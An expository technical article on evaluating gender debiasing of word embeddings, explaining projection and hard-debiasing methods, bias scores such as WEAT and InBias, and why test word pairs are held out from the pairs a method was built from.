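# Splitting gender-defining word pairs into training and test sets when evaluating debiasing

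## Gender directions in word embeddings and how debiasing removes them

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of usually about 300 numbers. A program computes the vectors from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Language software of the 2010s widely used embeddings for tasks such as ranking documents and judging whether a review was favourable. The vectors also reflected stereotypes in the text. For example, *nurse* was closer to *woman* than to *man*. Debiasing methods change the vectors to weaken such associations.

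Most gender debiasing methods use a short list of word pairs, such as he–she and man–woman, to locate gender in the embedding. Testing the result also requires gendered words. If these come from the same list, the score may look better than it would with other words. One way to avoid this is to use some pairs for debiasing and keep the others only for testing.

### Word vectors and pair differences

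The embeddings discussed here are static, meaning that each word has one vector, whatever the sentence. For example, *man* has the same vector in "oh man!" as in "the man crossed the street." Later language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and they have replaced static embeddings in most systems.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

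cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Many methods first rescale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the inner product.

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, in which *man* minus *woman* roughly equals *king* minus *queen*. A program can therefore complete "man is to king as woman is to …" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title.

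A defining pair is two words that differ in gender by definition, such as king–queen. Its pair difference is the vector of one word minus the vector of the other. Every defining pair would have the same pair difference if its two words differed only in gender. In practice, the differences are not parallel because words have other senses (one can *grandfather* a regulation but not *grandmother* it), each pair has its own associations, and word counts in any finite text contain noise.

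### From ten pairs to a gender subspace

Because single pairs are unreliable, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten. To check that each pair captured gender as people understand it, they asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind. A word counted as correctly sorted if its vector was closer to the pair's word of the matching gender than to the other word.

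| Defining pair | Correct on words gendered by definition | Correct on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

All ten pairs do far better than chance, but Mary–John, a pair of names, is weak on words gendered by definition, and female–male is weak on stereotypes.

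Principal component analysis turns the pairs into a gender subspace. The technique finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. For each pair i, take the mean μᵢ of its two vectors and subtract it from both. What remains is half the pair difference dᵢ, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.
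2. Multiply each remainder by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, average the two matrices within each pair, and add up these averages over all pairs. For n pairs this gives the matrix C = ¼ (d₁d₁ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ).
3. Keep the k directions b₁, …, b_k that account for most of C. Each has length 1 and stands at right angles to the others. Together they span the gender subspace B.

Step 1 centres the vectors within each pair. Standard principal component analysis of the pair differences would first subtract their average, which is largely the gender component the method is meant to find. The order of the words in a pair doesn't matter, because d and −d give the same product.

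Bolukbasi and colleagues used k = 1, which makes the subspace a single gender direction. In their embedding, that direction explained most of the variation among the ten pair differences. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues put the share at 60% in *It's All in the Name*. In an embedding they trained, the first direction explained only a little over 40%, and the first two together explained more than 70%.

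The gender direction also depends on the words used to compute it. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, computed one direction from gendered word pairs and another from ten common male and ten common female first names. Their inner product was 0.809, an angle of about 36 degrees. The two directions are similar, but removing one does not fully remove the other.

### Linear projection

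Dev and Phillips proposed the simplest way to use the subspace. Linear projection subtracts from every word vector its component in B:

w′ = w − P_B w, where P_B w = (w · b₁) b₁ + … + (w · b_k) b_k

In an invented two-dimensional example, the gender direction is the first coordinate, with female positive, and *nurse* is (0.28, 0.96). Projection removes the gender component of 0.28 and leaves (0, 0.96). In a real 300-dimensional embedding with one gender direction, projection doesn't change the vector in the 299 dimensions orthogonal to it.

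Linear projection removes the gender component from every word vector, including those for *he*, *she*, *king* and *queen*. Dev and Phillips expected *he* and *she* to end up in almost the same place because they differ in little besides gender. They expected *man* and *woman* to stay further apart because *man* has more senses. Dev and Phillips saw treating all words alike as an advantage because nobody has to decide which words should be neutral.

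### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing, the earlier method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, does require deciding which words are neutral, meaning that they should carry no gender, as with most names of occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 words that are gendered by definition, then trained a classifier to find more in the full vocabulary of 3 million words and phrases. They treated everything outside the resulting list of 6,449 entries as neutral.

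The first step, neutralising, removes the gender component from each neutral word and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − P_B w) / ‖w − P_B w‖

The second step, equalisation, works on a separate list of pairs. For each pair on that list, let μ be the mean of its two vectors and let ν = μ − P_B μ be the part of the mean that lies outside the gender subspace. Each word w of the pair then moves to

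w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (P_B w − P_B μ) / ‖P_B w − P_B μ‖

Both words now have the same part outside B, which is ν, and opposite parts inside it. To continue the invented example, let *she* be (0.6, 0.8) and *he* be (−0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (−0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and the words move to about (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7). The neutralised *nurse* is (0, 1). Before debiasing, the inner product of *nurse* was 0.94 with *she* and 0.35 with *he*; afterwards both are 0.7.

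This holds for any neutral word and any pair on the list, because the difference between two equalised words lies entirely inside B and a neutralised word has no component there. The inner product of the neutralised word with that difference is therefore zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave this proof.

The two methods therefore change different words:

| | Neutral words | Pairs on the equalisation list | Other gendered words, such as *actress* |
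|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | Lose their gender component | Lose their gender component | Lose their gender component |
| Hard debiasing | Lose their gender component, then return to length 1 | Move to mirrored positions | Stay where they were |

The equalisation list has 52 pairs, far more than the ten defining pairs. It includes eight of those ten (all but gal–guy and Mary–John) and many others, such as king–queen, uncle–aunt and brother–sister. A tester who avoids only the ten defining pairs can therefore still pick words that hard debiasing has equalised. The 2016 words are still in use, since WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, the guide to a software library for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings, prints both lists in full and loads them in its worked example.

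To evaluate hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues automatically generated the 150 best analogies to she–he and asked crowdworkers which ones reflected a stereotype. The share judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6% after debiasing. Using human judges is a strength of the design, but the analogies were all based on she–he, a pair that the method had both learned from and equalised. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also pointed out that much of the structure of gender bias remains after the procedure.

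### Three scores for gender bias

Crowdworkers are slow and expensive, and most later evaluations relied on scores that a program can compute from the vectors. Three of them recur.

**Direct bias** is the size of a neutral word's component along a gender direction g. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged it over a set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

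The exponent c sets how strict the measure is and is usually 1. The measure is 0 when no word in N has a component along g, and larger values mean more bias. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, it is 0.08.

**WEAT**, the Word Embedding Association Test, compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets. It comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in 2017, who modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair up concepts. The calculation starts with the association of one word w with two sets A and B:

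s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over b in B)

The WEAT score adds up these associations over one set of target words, X, and subtracts the sum over another set of equal size, Y. The effect size uses averages and divides by the spread:

effect size = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

On either measure, 0 means no difference between X and Y, and a positive value means X is more strongly associated with A, relative to B, than Y is. An effect size cannot exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in an earlier draft of the work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 with male names as X, female names as Y, career words as A and family words as B.

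"WEAT score" refers to different quantities in different papers, so readers should check the definition before comparing results. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) uses averages where Caliskan and colleagues used sums, and *VERB* (2021) divides by the standard deviation, which brings its score close to the effect size. If a debiasing method shrinks every association to a tenth of its size, a score without that division also falls to a tenth, but the effect size stays the same because the standard deviation shrinks along with the averages.

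**InBias** is the average gap between a neutral word's distance to a set of male words, S_M, and its distance to a set of female words, S_F:

InBias = (1/N) Σ |dis(w, S_M) − dis(w, S_F)|, where dis(w, S) is the average of 1 − cos(w, s) over s in S

Here N is the number of neutral words. A score of 0 means that every neutral word is, on average, as close to the male words as to the female words. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, introduced the score for languages such as Spanish, where an occupation often has a masculine and a feminine form. They compared the masculine form's distance to the male words with the feminine form's distance to the female words. Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, restricted the score to neutral words with a single form, which gives the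 formula above. With a single form, the 1s in the formula cancel, and each term is the absolute value of the WEAT association s(w, S_M, S_F).

All three scores require gendered words. Direct bias uses them to obtain g, WEAT uses them for two of its four sets, and InBias uses them for S_M and S_F. The tester must choose these words, and the obvious candidates are the ones that debiasing methods already use. Of the sixteen gendered words in the WEAT comparison of mathematics with the arts, twelve occur among the ten defining pairs and two, *brother* and *sister*, are on the equalisation list, which leaves only *him* and *hers*. Zhao and colleagues took their English gender words from Bolukbasi and colleagues and used them to score an embedding debiased by the 2016 method. InBias fell from 0.0830 to 0.0501. Some of that fall may reflect the shared words, but the figures do not show how much.

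### Training sets and test sets

The standard precaution against this kind of problem in machine learning is to test a model on data that played no part in fitting it. A developer who builds a spam filter fits it to one collection of labelled emails, the training set, and measures its accuracy on another, the test set. If the developer used the same emails for both, a filter that had merely memorised them would get a perfect score and could still fail on new ones. When examples are scarce, developers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. Bolukbasi and colleagues cross-validated the classifier that extended their list of gendered words, but they estimated the gender direction from all ten pairs at once, without holding any out.

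In *Unpacking Bias*, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024) collected the 40 gendered words used in a set of common bias tests and found that all of them were also in the debiasing word list they had assembled from two earlier papers. They argued that a debiasing method should not be evaluated on words it has learned from, just as training examples should not appear in a test set.

Training pairs are the defining pairs that a method uses in any step, such as estimating the gender subspace or equalisation. Held-out pairs are defining pairs used only for testing. Leakage occurs when the test uses words or directions that the method was built from, which makes the score better than it would be on new words. The analogy with spam is imperfect because emails arrive by the million, whereas English has only a few dozen common defining pairs. These pairs also differ in quality and overlap in meaning,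 so the choice of which to hold out matters.

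## Why a debiasing method scores too well on the pairs it was built from

A debiased embedding scores better on its training pairs partly because the method removes directions computed from those same pairs. This part of the improvement would appear even if the directions did not capture gender. Its size depends on the number of training pairs, how much their differences vary, and how many directions the method removes.

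### The score on a removed direction is always zero

Linear projection replaces each word vector w with w′ = w − P_B w, so for every vector b in the gender subspace B,

w′ · b = w · b − (P_B w) · b = 0

The two terms are equal because b lies in B, so the part of w orthogonal to B contributes nothing to w · b. The result would be the same if B came from names of colours or from random numbers, because the derivation doesn't depend on gender.

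Direct bias along a direction in B therefore drops to zero for every projected word, however badly B describes gender. In sample output from the documentation of Responsibly, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, the direct bias of occupation names in the Google News embedding falls from 0.073 to 0.0000000018. The software estimates a gender direction once, removes it from the neutral words, and then measures bias along that same direction, so only rounding error remains. A user can give the scoring function a different list of neutral words, but not a different direction.

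A score that close to zero is a warning sign, because two random unit vectors in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. Even a word with no gender bias would therefore normally score above zero on a direction not used in debiasing.

Testing on new neutral words does not solve the problem, because the identity holds for every projected word. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, estimated a direction for grammatical gender from Spanish and French nouns. They used five-fold cross-validation, so the test nouns played no part in the estimate. As written, though, their equations remove the direction from each test noun and then measure the noun's cosine with that same direction. This gives 0 for every noun, whatever direction is used, so the reduction in gender would always be 100%.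 Xiao and Li report 93% for their best method, and one of their formulas includes a different direction, so their program probably computed something other than these equations.

### Part of the score remains along other directions

Now let h be a unit vector along the difference of a held-out pair. After projection, the score of w along h is

w′ · h = w · (I − P_B)h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The vector (I − P_B)h is the part of h outside B. Its length is sin θ, where θ is the angle between h and B. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths,

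|w′ · h| ≤ ‖w‖ sin θ

If h lies in B, the angle and the score are both 0. If h is at right angles to B, projection does not change the score. Held-out pairs usually fall in between.

In an invented three-dimensional example, debiasing removes the direction b = (1, 0, 0). The held-out direction is h = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the neutral word is w = (0.3, 0.4, 0.866). Projection sets the first coordinate of w to zero, which gives w′ = (0, 0.4, 0.866).

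| Direction used for the score | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| b, from the training pairs | 0.3 | 0 |
| h, from a held-out pair | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Debiasing removes the bias along the training direction but leaves half of it along the held-out direction. The angle between b and h is about 37 degrees, close to the 36 degrees that Dev and Phillips found between a direction from gendered words and one from first names.

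The score along h can also rise. If the first coordinate of w is −0.3 instead of 0.3, the score along h before projection is −0.24 + 0.24 = 0. Projection removes the −0.24 and leaves a score of 0.24. A word can therefore look more biased on a held-out pair after debiasing, which is impossible on a removed direction.

An experiment by Bansal and colleagues on embeddings of four languages in a shared space shows both effects. They removed the gender direction of one language and measured how much the neutral words' components along each language's gender direction changed. When they removed the English direction, the relative change was 1.0 for English, 0.143 for Hindi, 0.137 for Bengali and 0.038 for Telugu. The English figure is 1.0 by construction. The other three are measurements, although they reflect differences between languages as well as between word lists. Within English, Dev, Li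 and colleagues (2020) found in *OSCAR* that removing the he–she direction lowered a score on *he* and *she* far more than the same score on other gendered words.

### Equalised pairs no longer distinguish neutral words

Hard debiasing also affects testing because it gives a neutral word the same inner product with both words of an equalised pair, as Bolukbasi and colleagues proved. The neutral word is also the same distance from both, because all the vectors have length 1 and the squared distance between unit vectors u and v is 2 − 2 u · v.

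This determines the result of any test that uses only neutral words and equalised pairs:

- InBias is 0 if S_M contains the male words of equalised pairs and S_F the female words.
- The WEAT association of every neutral word is 0 if A and B contain the two halves of equalised pairs.
- The WEAT effect size becomes 0 divided by 0. A program will either report an error or divide one rounding error by another, which can produce a large number with no meaning.

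Tests that mix equalised pairs with other words are harder to recognise. In the WEAT comparison of mathematics with the arts, which uses eight words for each gender, all except *him* and *hers* form seven pairs on the 2016 equalisation list. After hard debiasing, these seven pairs cancel out for every neutral word, and the association becomes

s(w, A, B) = (cos(w, *him*) − cos(w, *hers*)) / 8

The test result depends on only two of the sixteen gendered words. Dividing by 8 makes the unscaled WEAT score small but doesn't change the effect size, so the two versions of WEAT can lead to opposite conclusions about the same debiased embedding.

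Testers also need to check which pairs their software equalises. The Responsibly software adds the ten defining pairs to the equalisation list, so gal–guy and Mary–John also give perfect scores, although the original list leaves them out.

### How large the inflation is in a simple model

The identities show that scores on training pairs are inflated, but not by how much. This subsection uses an idealised model to show what the inflation depends on. The model is the author's own calculation, not a published result.

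Suppose that the difference of pair i is

dᵢ = g + eᵢ

Here g is a unit vector shared by all gender pairs, and eᵢ is noise specific to pair i. Each eᵢ has squared length s² and is perpendicular to g and to the noise of every other pair. This simplification is reasonable because independent random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

The quantity of interest is the share of a pair difference's squared length that debiasing removes. This share equals cos² θ, where θ is again the angle between the pair difference and B. A higher share therefore means a lower limit on the bias that can remain. With n training pairs and one direction removed (k = 1), the calculation has four steps:

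1. All training pairs play the same role, so the first principal component points along their average difference, g + (e₁ + … + e_n)/n. Averaging divides the squared length of the noise by n, so the average has squared length 1 + s²/n.
2. The inner product of a training pair's difference with this average is 1 + s²/n. The 1 comes from g, and s²/n comes from the pair's own noise, which is part of the average. Squaring this and dividing by the squared length of the average gives the squared length removed, 1 + s²/n.
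3. The noise of a held-out pair is not part of the average, so the inner product is only 1. The squared length removed is 1/(1 + s²/n).
4. Every pair difference has total squared length 1 + s². Dividing by this gives the two shares.

Training share = (1 + s²/n) / (1 + s²)

Held-out share = 1 / [(1 + s²/n)(1 + s²)]

The training share is larger by a factor of (1 + s²/n)². The results below are for s² = 1, where half of each pair difference is noise.

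| Training pairs (n) | Directions removed (k) | Share removed from training pairs | Share removed from held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 70% | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 45% |

The score is most inflated when a method is built from a single pair, such as he–she. The method removes all of that pair's difference, including the noise, but only a quarter of a new pair's difference. With ten pairs and one direction, the gap between the shares removed from the original and new pairs is just under 10 percentage points. With 50 pairs, it would be about 2 points. If the pairs had no noise, both shares would be 100% and the score would not be inflated.

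Real pairs have noise. In the model, the training share for k = 1 equals the share of variation that the first principal component explains. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reported that this component explained 60% of the variation in the ten pairs from 2016. If those pairs followed the model, s² would be 0.8 and the held-out share would be 51%.

The held-out share understates the share of gender that debiasing removes. With ten pairs and s² = 1, projection removes 91% of the squared length of g, but the held-out share is only 45% because half of the new pair's difference is noise that can't be learned from the training pairs. Even unlimited training pairs would only raise it to 50%. A held-out share well below 100% therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed.

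Some of the remainder may be unrelated to gender, such as the use of *grandfather* as a verb. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also observed that *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, with a larger gap than for other gender pairs, and they regarded this as a gender bias specific to *grandmother*. This bias would count as noise under the model, even though it matters to someone who wants to remove stereotypes.

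### Why more directions always look better on training pairs

Removing the first k principal components removes exactly the share of the training pairs' variation that they explain. A chart of explained variance is therefore a score on the training pairs. This score cannot fall as k grows, and with n training pairs it reaches 100% by k = n, because n pair differences span at most n dimensions.

In the model with ten pairs, the first component explains 55% of the variation and each of the other nine explains 5%, so four directions remove 70% and ten remove everything. But the nine extra directions contain only the training pairs' noise, because they are combinations of pair differences in which g cancels out. A held-out pair has no component along them, so the share removed from it stays at 45%. Bansal and colleagues used four directions and ten training pairs for each language, as in the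 third row of the table. If they had scored their method on those ten pairs, they could not have told whether the last three directions had any value.

A larger k does help if several pairs share something besides g. For example, family words such as mother–father may have a common component that pronouns lack. To represent this, suppose that the model has a second shared vector with squared length 0.5, at right angles to g. Half of the pair differences contain it with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. With ten training pairs and s² = 1, the author's calculation gives:

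| Directions removed (k) | Share removed from training pairs | Share removed from held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 36% |
| 2 | 68% | 53% |
| 3 | 72% | 53% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% |

The second direction improves the result on new pairs, and the others do not. Only the held-out column shows the difference.

The held-out share cannot fall as k grows either, because each larger subspace contains the smaller ones. Removing all 300 dimensions would remove every pair difference, along with all the other information in the embedding. A tester choosing k should therefore look for the point where the held-out share stops rising and check how much useful information each added direction removes.

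### A placebo made of unrelated words

A debiasing method can score perfectly on the pairs it was built from even when those pairs have nothing to do with gender. Suppose someone replaces the ten defining pairs with ten pairs of unrelated words, such as pencil–river and carpet–Tuesday, and removes the directions of all ten pair differences from a 300-dimensional embedding. This removes 100% of the ten differences, just as it would with gender pairs, and leaves every projected word with zero "bias" along each of the ten directions.

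For a new unrelated pair, projection removes about 3% of the difference, because a random direction has on average 10/300 of its squared length in a given ten-dimensional subspace. For gender pairs, the corresponding figure in the first model was 45%. These are again the author's calculations. Vectors in a real embedding are not spread evenly over all directions, so a real placebo would probably remove somewhat more than 3%.

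The placebo also gives a baseline for smaller values of k. If ten unrelated pair differences are equally long and at right angles to each other, each direction removes a tenth of their variation, so four directions remove 40%. The baseline for the 70% in the first model is therefore 40%, not 0%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their gender pairs with random vectors when they looked for the gender direction. They drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, computed the principal components, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. For the random vectors, the explained variance declined gradually from one component to the next, whereas for the ten gender pairs the first component explained far more than any other. This is good evidence that the gender pairs share a direction, and it does not require held-out pairs. Responsibly has a related check that stops the program if the first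 component explains less than half of the variance. A set of unrelated pairs would fail it. Neither check measures how well debiasing works on a new pair.

### What the proof of debiasing covers

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves mathematically that projection removes bias, but the proof covers only the pairs that define the subspace.

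The proof concerns embedding programs that implicitly factorise a matrix M, including GloVe and the skip-gram version of word2vec. Each entry M_{w,x} measures how strongly the words w and x occur together in the training text. The program approximates M by the product WCᵀ, where the rows of W are the word vectors and the rows of C are context vectors, which represent words as neighbours of other words.

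Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a set S of word pairs if M_{w,x} = M_{w,y} for every pair (x, y) in S. For example, *door* is unbiased with respect to male–female if it is equally associated with *male* and *female* in the text. The definition does not distinguish stereotypes from legitimate associations, so *queen* would also count as biased.

The theorem takes B to be the span of all the pair differences in S, which means every vector that can be formed by scaling and adding them. If projection removes B from every word outside S, the matrix rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased with respect to S. The proof has three steps:

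1. Let x_c and y_c be the context vectors of x and y. Then M_{w,x} = M_{w,y} exactly when w · (x_c − y_c) = 0.
2. Under the theorem's assumptions, every context vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector. So w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).
3. The difference x − y lies in B, and a projected word has no component in B. The product is therefore zero.

The last step is the identity w′ · b = 0. The theorem adds the interpretation that projection has the same effect as training the embedding on text in which other words are equally associated with both members of each pair.

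The proof requires WCᵀ to equal M exactly, but in real embeddings the two are only approximately equal. It also requires that the vectors not be rescaled to length 1 before debiasing, although Bolukbasi and colleagues did rescale them. Finally, B must be the full span of the pair differences, not just their first principal component. With ten pairs, this usually means removing ten directions, the setting in which the model gave 100% for training pairs and 45% for held-out pairs. The proof therefore applies where the training score is least informative about new pairs.

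Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the main limit. If S contains only man–woman, the theorem does not show that a word is unbiased with respect to policeman–policewoman, because the two pair differences may not be the same. The result extends to another pair only if that pair's difference also lies in B.

They also make an argument that would reduce the need for held-out pairs. For their own measure of association, they expect it to make little difference whether king–queen or man–woman is used, provided that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. In the model, this condition corresponds to s² near 0, where the inflation vanishes. The argument is correct under that condition, but if the first component explains only 60% of the variation among the ten defining pairs, the pairs' difference vectors are far from identical.

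### Why direct bias can vanish while WEAT remains

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) show how much debiasing results depend on the direction used for measurement. For GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings, they computed principal components from the differences between the words in each defining pair, removed an increasing number of these components, and measured direct bias and WEAT after each step. They also removed each component separately.

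The first component explained about 48% of the variation, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings, and it stayed there. Removing any other component alone barely affected it. WEAT changed more slowly and irregularly as more components were removed. Kresin and colleagues concluded that direct bias is concentrated in the first component, while the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions.

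The conclusion about direct bias depends on the direction used to measure it. The paper's formula uses "a gender direction g", but the paper does not state which pairs g came from. If g is the first component itself, both findings about direct bias follow from the arithmetic. Removing g makes every score along g zero, and removing a component at right angles to g leaves those scores unchanged. The same would happen in any embedding, even with unrelated pairs such as pencil–river and carpet–Tuesday. The drop to zero would then confirm that the program carried out the projection correctly, but it would not be evidence that gender bias lies in a single direction.

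The reported pattern closely fits this explanation but does not prove it. If g came from held-out pairs instead, the collapse in the score would be a substantial finding, because a direction from new pairs would normally lie partly outside the removed subspace and some of the score would remain.

The explained variance is informative either way, because it shows how similar the pair differences are. Two measures of damage that don't use g are also informative either way. As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, the word vectors moved steadily further from their original positions, and words generally kept fewer of their nearest neighbours. Removing extra directions therefore does more damage, even when it brings no benefit on new pairs.

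The contrast with WEAT has two possible explanations. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, an unfinished documentation page, also notes that WEAT still finds gender bias in word2vec after debiasing with the 2016 methods. It suggests that WEAT may measure bias "in a more profound sense". But the two scores are closely related. For vectors of length 1, the WEAT association can be written as

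s(w, A, B) = w · (ā − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the vectors in A and B. This is also a score along a direction, namely ā − b̄. If that direction lies partly outside the removed subspace, some of the association will normally remain, and it can rise as well as fall when debiasing removes more components. WEAT may therefore behave differently because it captures another kind of bias, or simply because it uses other words.

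A tester could separate these explanations by computing direct bias along ā − b̄, using the same gendered words as WEAT, for each number of removed components. If direct bias also declined slowly and irregularly, the choice of words would explain much of the contrast. If it still dropped sharply after the first component while WEAT did not, the two scores would measure different things.

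## How to divide the word pairs

To avoid leakage, a tester has to choose the held-out defining pairs before any debiasing. A random draw is not enough because many pairs are closely related. For example, holding out *dads*–*moms* achieves little if *dad*–*mom* is a training pair. The tester must also remove the held-out words from every other list that the debiasing method uses.

### A study in four languages

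Bansal and colleagues collected 20 defining pairs in English, 20 in Hindi, 21 in Bengali and 15 in Telugu. In each language they used 10 pairs for training, which left 10, 10, 11 and 5 for testing. They tested on separate pairs because, they wrote, computing InBias on the training pairs "would typically lead to better values of metrics". They also argued that a subspace that captures gender in general should work on new pairs.

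They debiased fastText embeddings by linear projection with four directions (k = 4) and computed InBias for 86 to 109 neutral words per language. They also ran a test that needs no defining pairs. For each embedding, they trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from short biographies, after deleting names and gendered pronouns. The occupation gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between men's and women's biographies, averaged over occupations.

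| Language | Held-out pairs | InBias before | InBias after | Occupation gap before | Occupation gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0.014 | 0.0 | 7.47 | 7.45 |
| Hindi | 10 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 6.76 | 7.76 |
| Bengali | 11 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 7.56 | 7.52 |
| Telugu | 5 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 7.50 | 7.28 |

InBias fell by 47% in Hindi, 31% in Bengali and 55% in Telugu. The English result is surprisingly good, since held-out pairs normally keep some of their score. Rounding may hide a small remaining score, and related pairs in both the training and test sets could also have lowered it. Bansal and colleagues write in one passage that they built the subspace from a language's gender pairs, without restricting these to the training pairs, but they specify the training pairs in their results section.

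The high starting value for Telugu may be partly due to its short test list. InBias averages over the gendered words before taking the absolute value, so the quirks of individual pairs tend to cancel out, though less fully with five pairs than with ten.

Results on held-out pairs can also be evidence against a method. Bansal and colleagues tried a second way of finding the four directions, based on extreme values instead of large variance. With this variant, InBias rose from 0.015 to 0.019 in Hindi and from 0.016 to 0.023 in Bengali, so they preferred principal component analysis.

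Changes in the occupation gap hardly matched changes in InBias. In English the gap shrank by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. In Hindi it grew by one point, although it shrank for 65% of the occupations. Hindi accuracy on a separate news classification task also fell, from 45.6% to 41.0%. The biographies in the three Indian languages were machine translations from English, which may have added noise. Even so, a better score on held-out pairs clearly did not guarantee a smaller gap in an application.

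Bansal and colleagues removed one language's gender direction and measured the effect along another's. The relative change ranged from 0.023 (Hindi direction, Telugu words) to 0.345 (Bengali direction, English words). These figures include increases as well as decreases, so the average reduction may have been smaller.

Because of these low figures, they combined training pairs from both languages when debiasing bilingual embeddings. This lowered held-out InBias by 38% to 71% in the twelve combinations they tested. Using one language's pairs alone raised it in 5 of 24 cases.

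Bansal and colleagues report InBias only for held-out pairs, so they do not measure the leakage that their split prevents. A second score on the ten training pairs would have shown how much difference the split made. They also varied the number and choice of training pairs and found that InBias changed little, but they give no figures.

### Keeping related pairs on the same side

Testers should assign whole pairs, not single words, to the training or test set. Debiasing methods learn gender from the differences between paired words, and randomly splitting the words in half would separate about half of the pairs. It could also put *king* in one set and *queen* in the other, although the two words have much in common besides gender.

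Whole pairs can still share a word, as *him*–*her* and *his*–*her* do, so any peculiarity of *her* affects both pair differences. We can estimate how much this matters with the simple model from the previous section, in which each pair difference is a shared gender vector g plus noise of squared length s². Suppose that the noise of a held-out pair has an inner product of ρs² with the noise of one training pair and is perpendicular to the noise of the others. If each word contributes half of its pair's noise, two pairs with one word in common have ρ = 0.5.

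With one direction removed, the inner product of the held-out difference with the average training difference rises from 1 to 1 + ρs²/n. The share of the held-out difference that debiasing removes is therefore

(1 + ρs²/n)² / [(1 + s²/n)(1 + s²)]

The results below are the author's calculations for s² = 1. The last row uses the full span of the training differences.

| Training pairs (n) | Directions removed (k) | Share removed from an unrelated held-out pair | Share removed from a held-out pair with ρ = 0.5 | Share removed from a training pair |
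|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 56% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 45% | 61% | 100% |

A test pair related to a training pair inflates the score most when the method learns from only one pair. For example, a method trained on *he*–*she* may score much better on *him*–*her* than on *uncle*–*aunt*. When the method learns from ten pairs and removes one direction, a single related pair adds only about 5 percentage points to the score, but the effect grows as more directions are removed.

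The model covers pairs that share a word, but other pairs can also have similar noise. These should stay together:

- forms of the same pronouns, such as *he*–*she*, *him*–*her*, *his*–*her* and *himself*–*herself*
- singulars and plurals, such as *king*–*queen* and *kings*–*queens*
- capitalised and lower-case forms, such as *Dad*–*Mom* and *dad*–*mom*
- compounds and derived words, such as *father*–*mother* and *fatherhood*–*motherhood*.

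FastText builds a word's vector partly from sequences of letters within the word, so *chairwoman* shares some of its vector with *woman*. A tester using fastText should therefore put *man*–*woman* and *chairman*–*chairwoman* in the same group, but one using word2vec or GloVe can reasonably separate them.

### A step-by-step procedure

The following procedure works for any method that changes an existing embedding:

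1. List every word that the debiasing method uses, and note what it uses the word for.
2. Put related pairs into groups.
3. Assign whole groups to training or testing before computing any score.
4. Remove the held-out words and their other forms from all of the method's lists.
5. Choose settings, such as the number of directions k, using only the training groups.
6. Debias the embedding, and compute the score before and after on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs.
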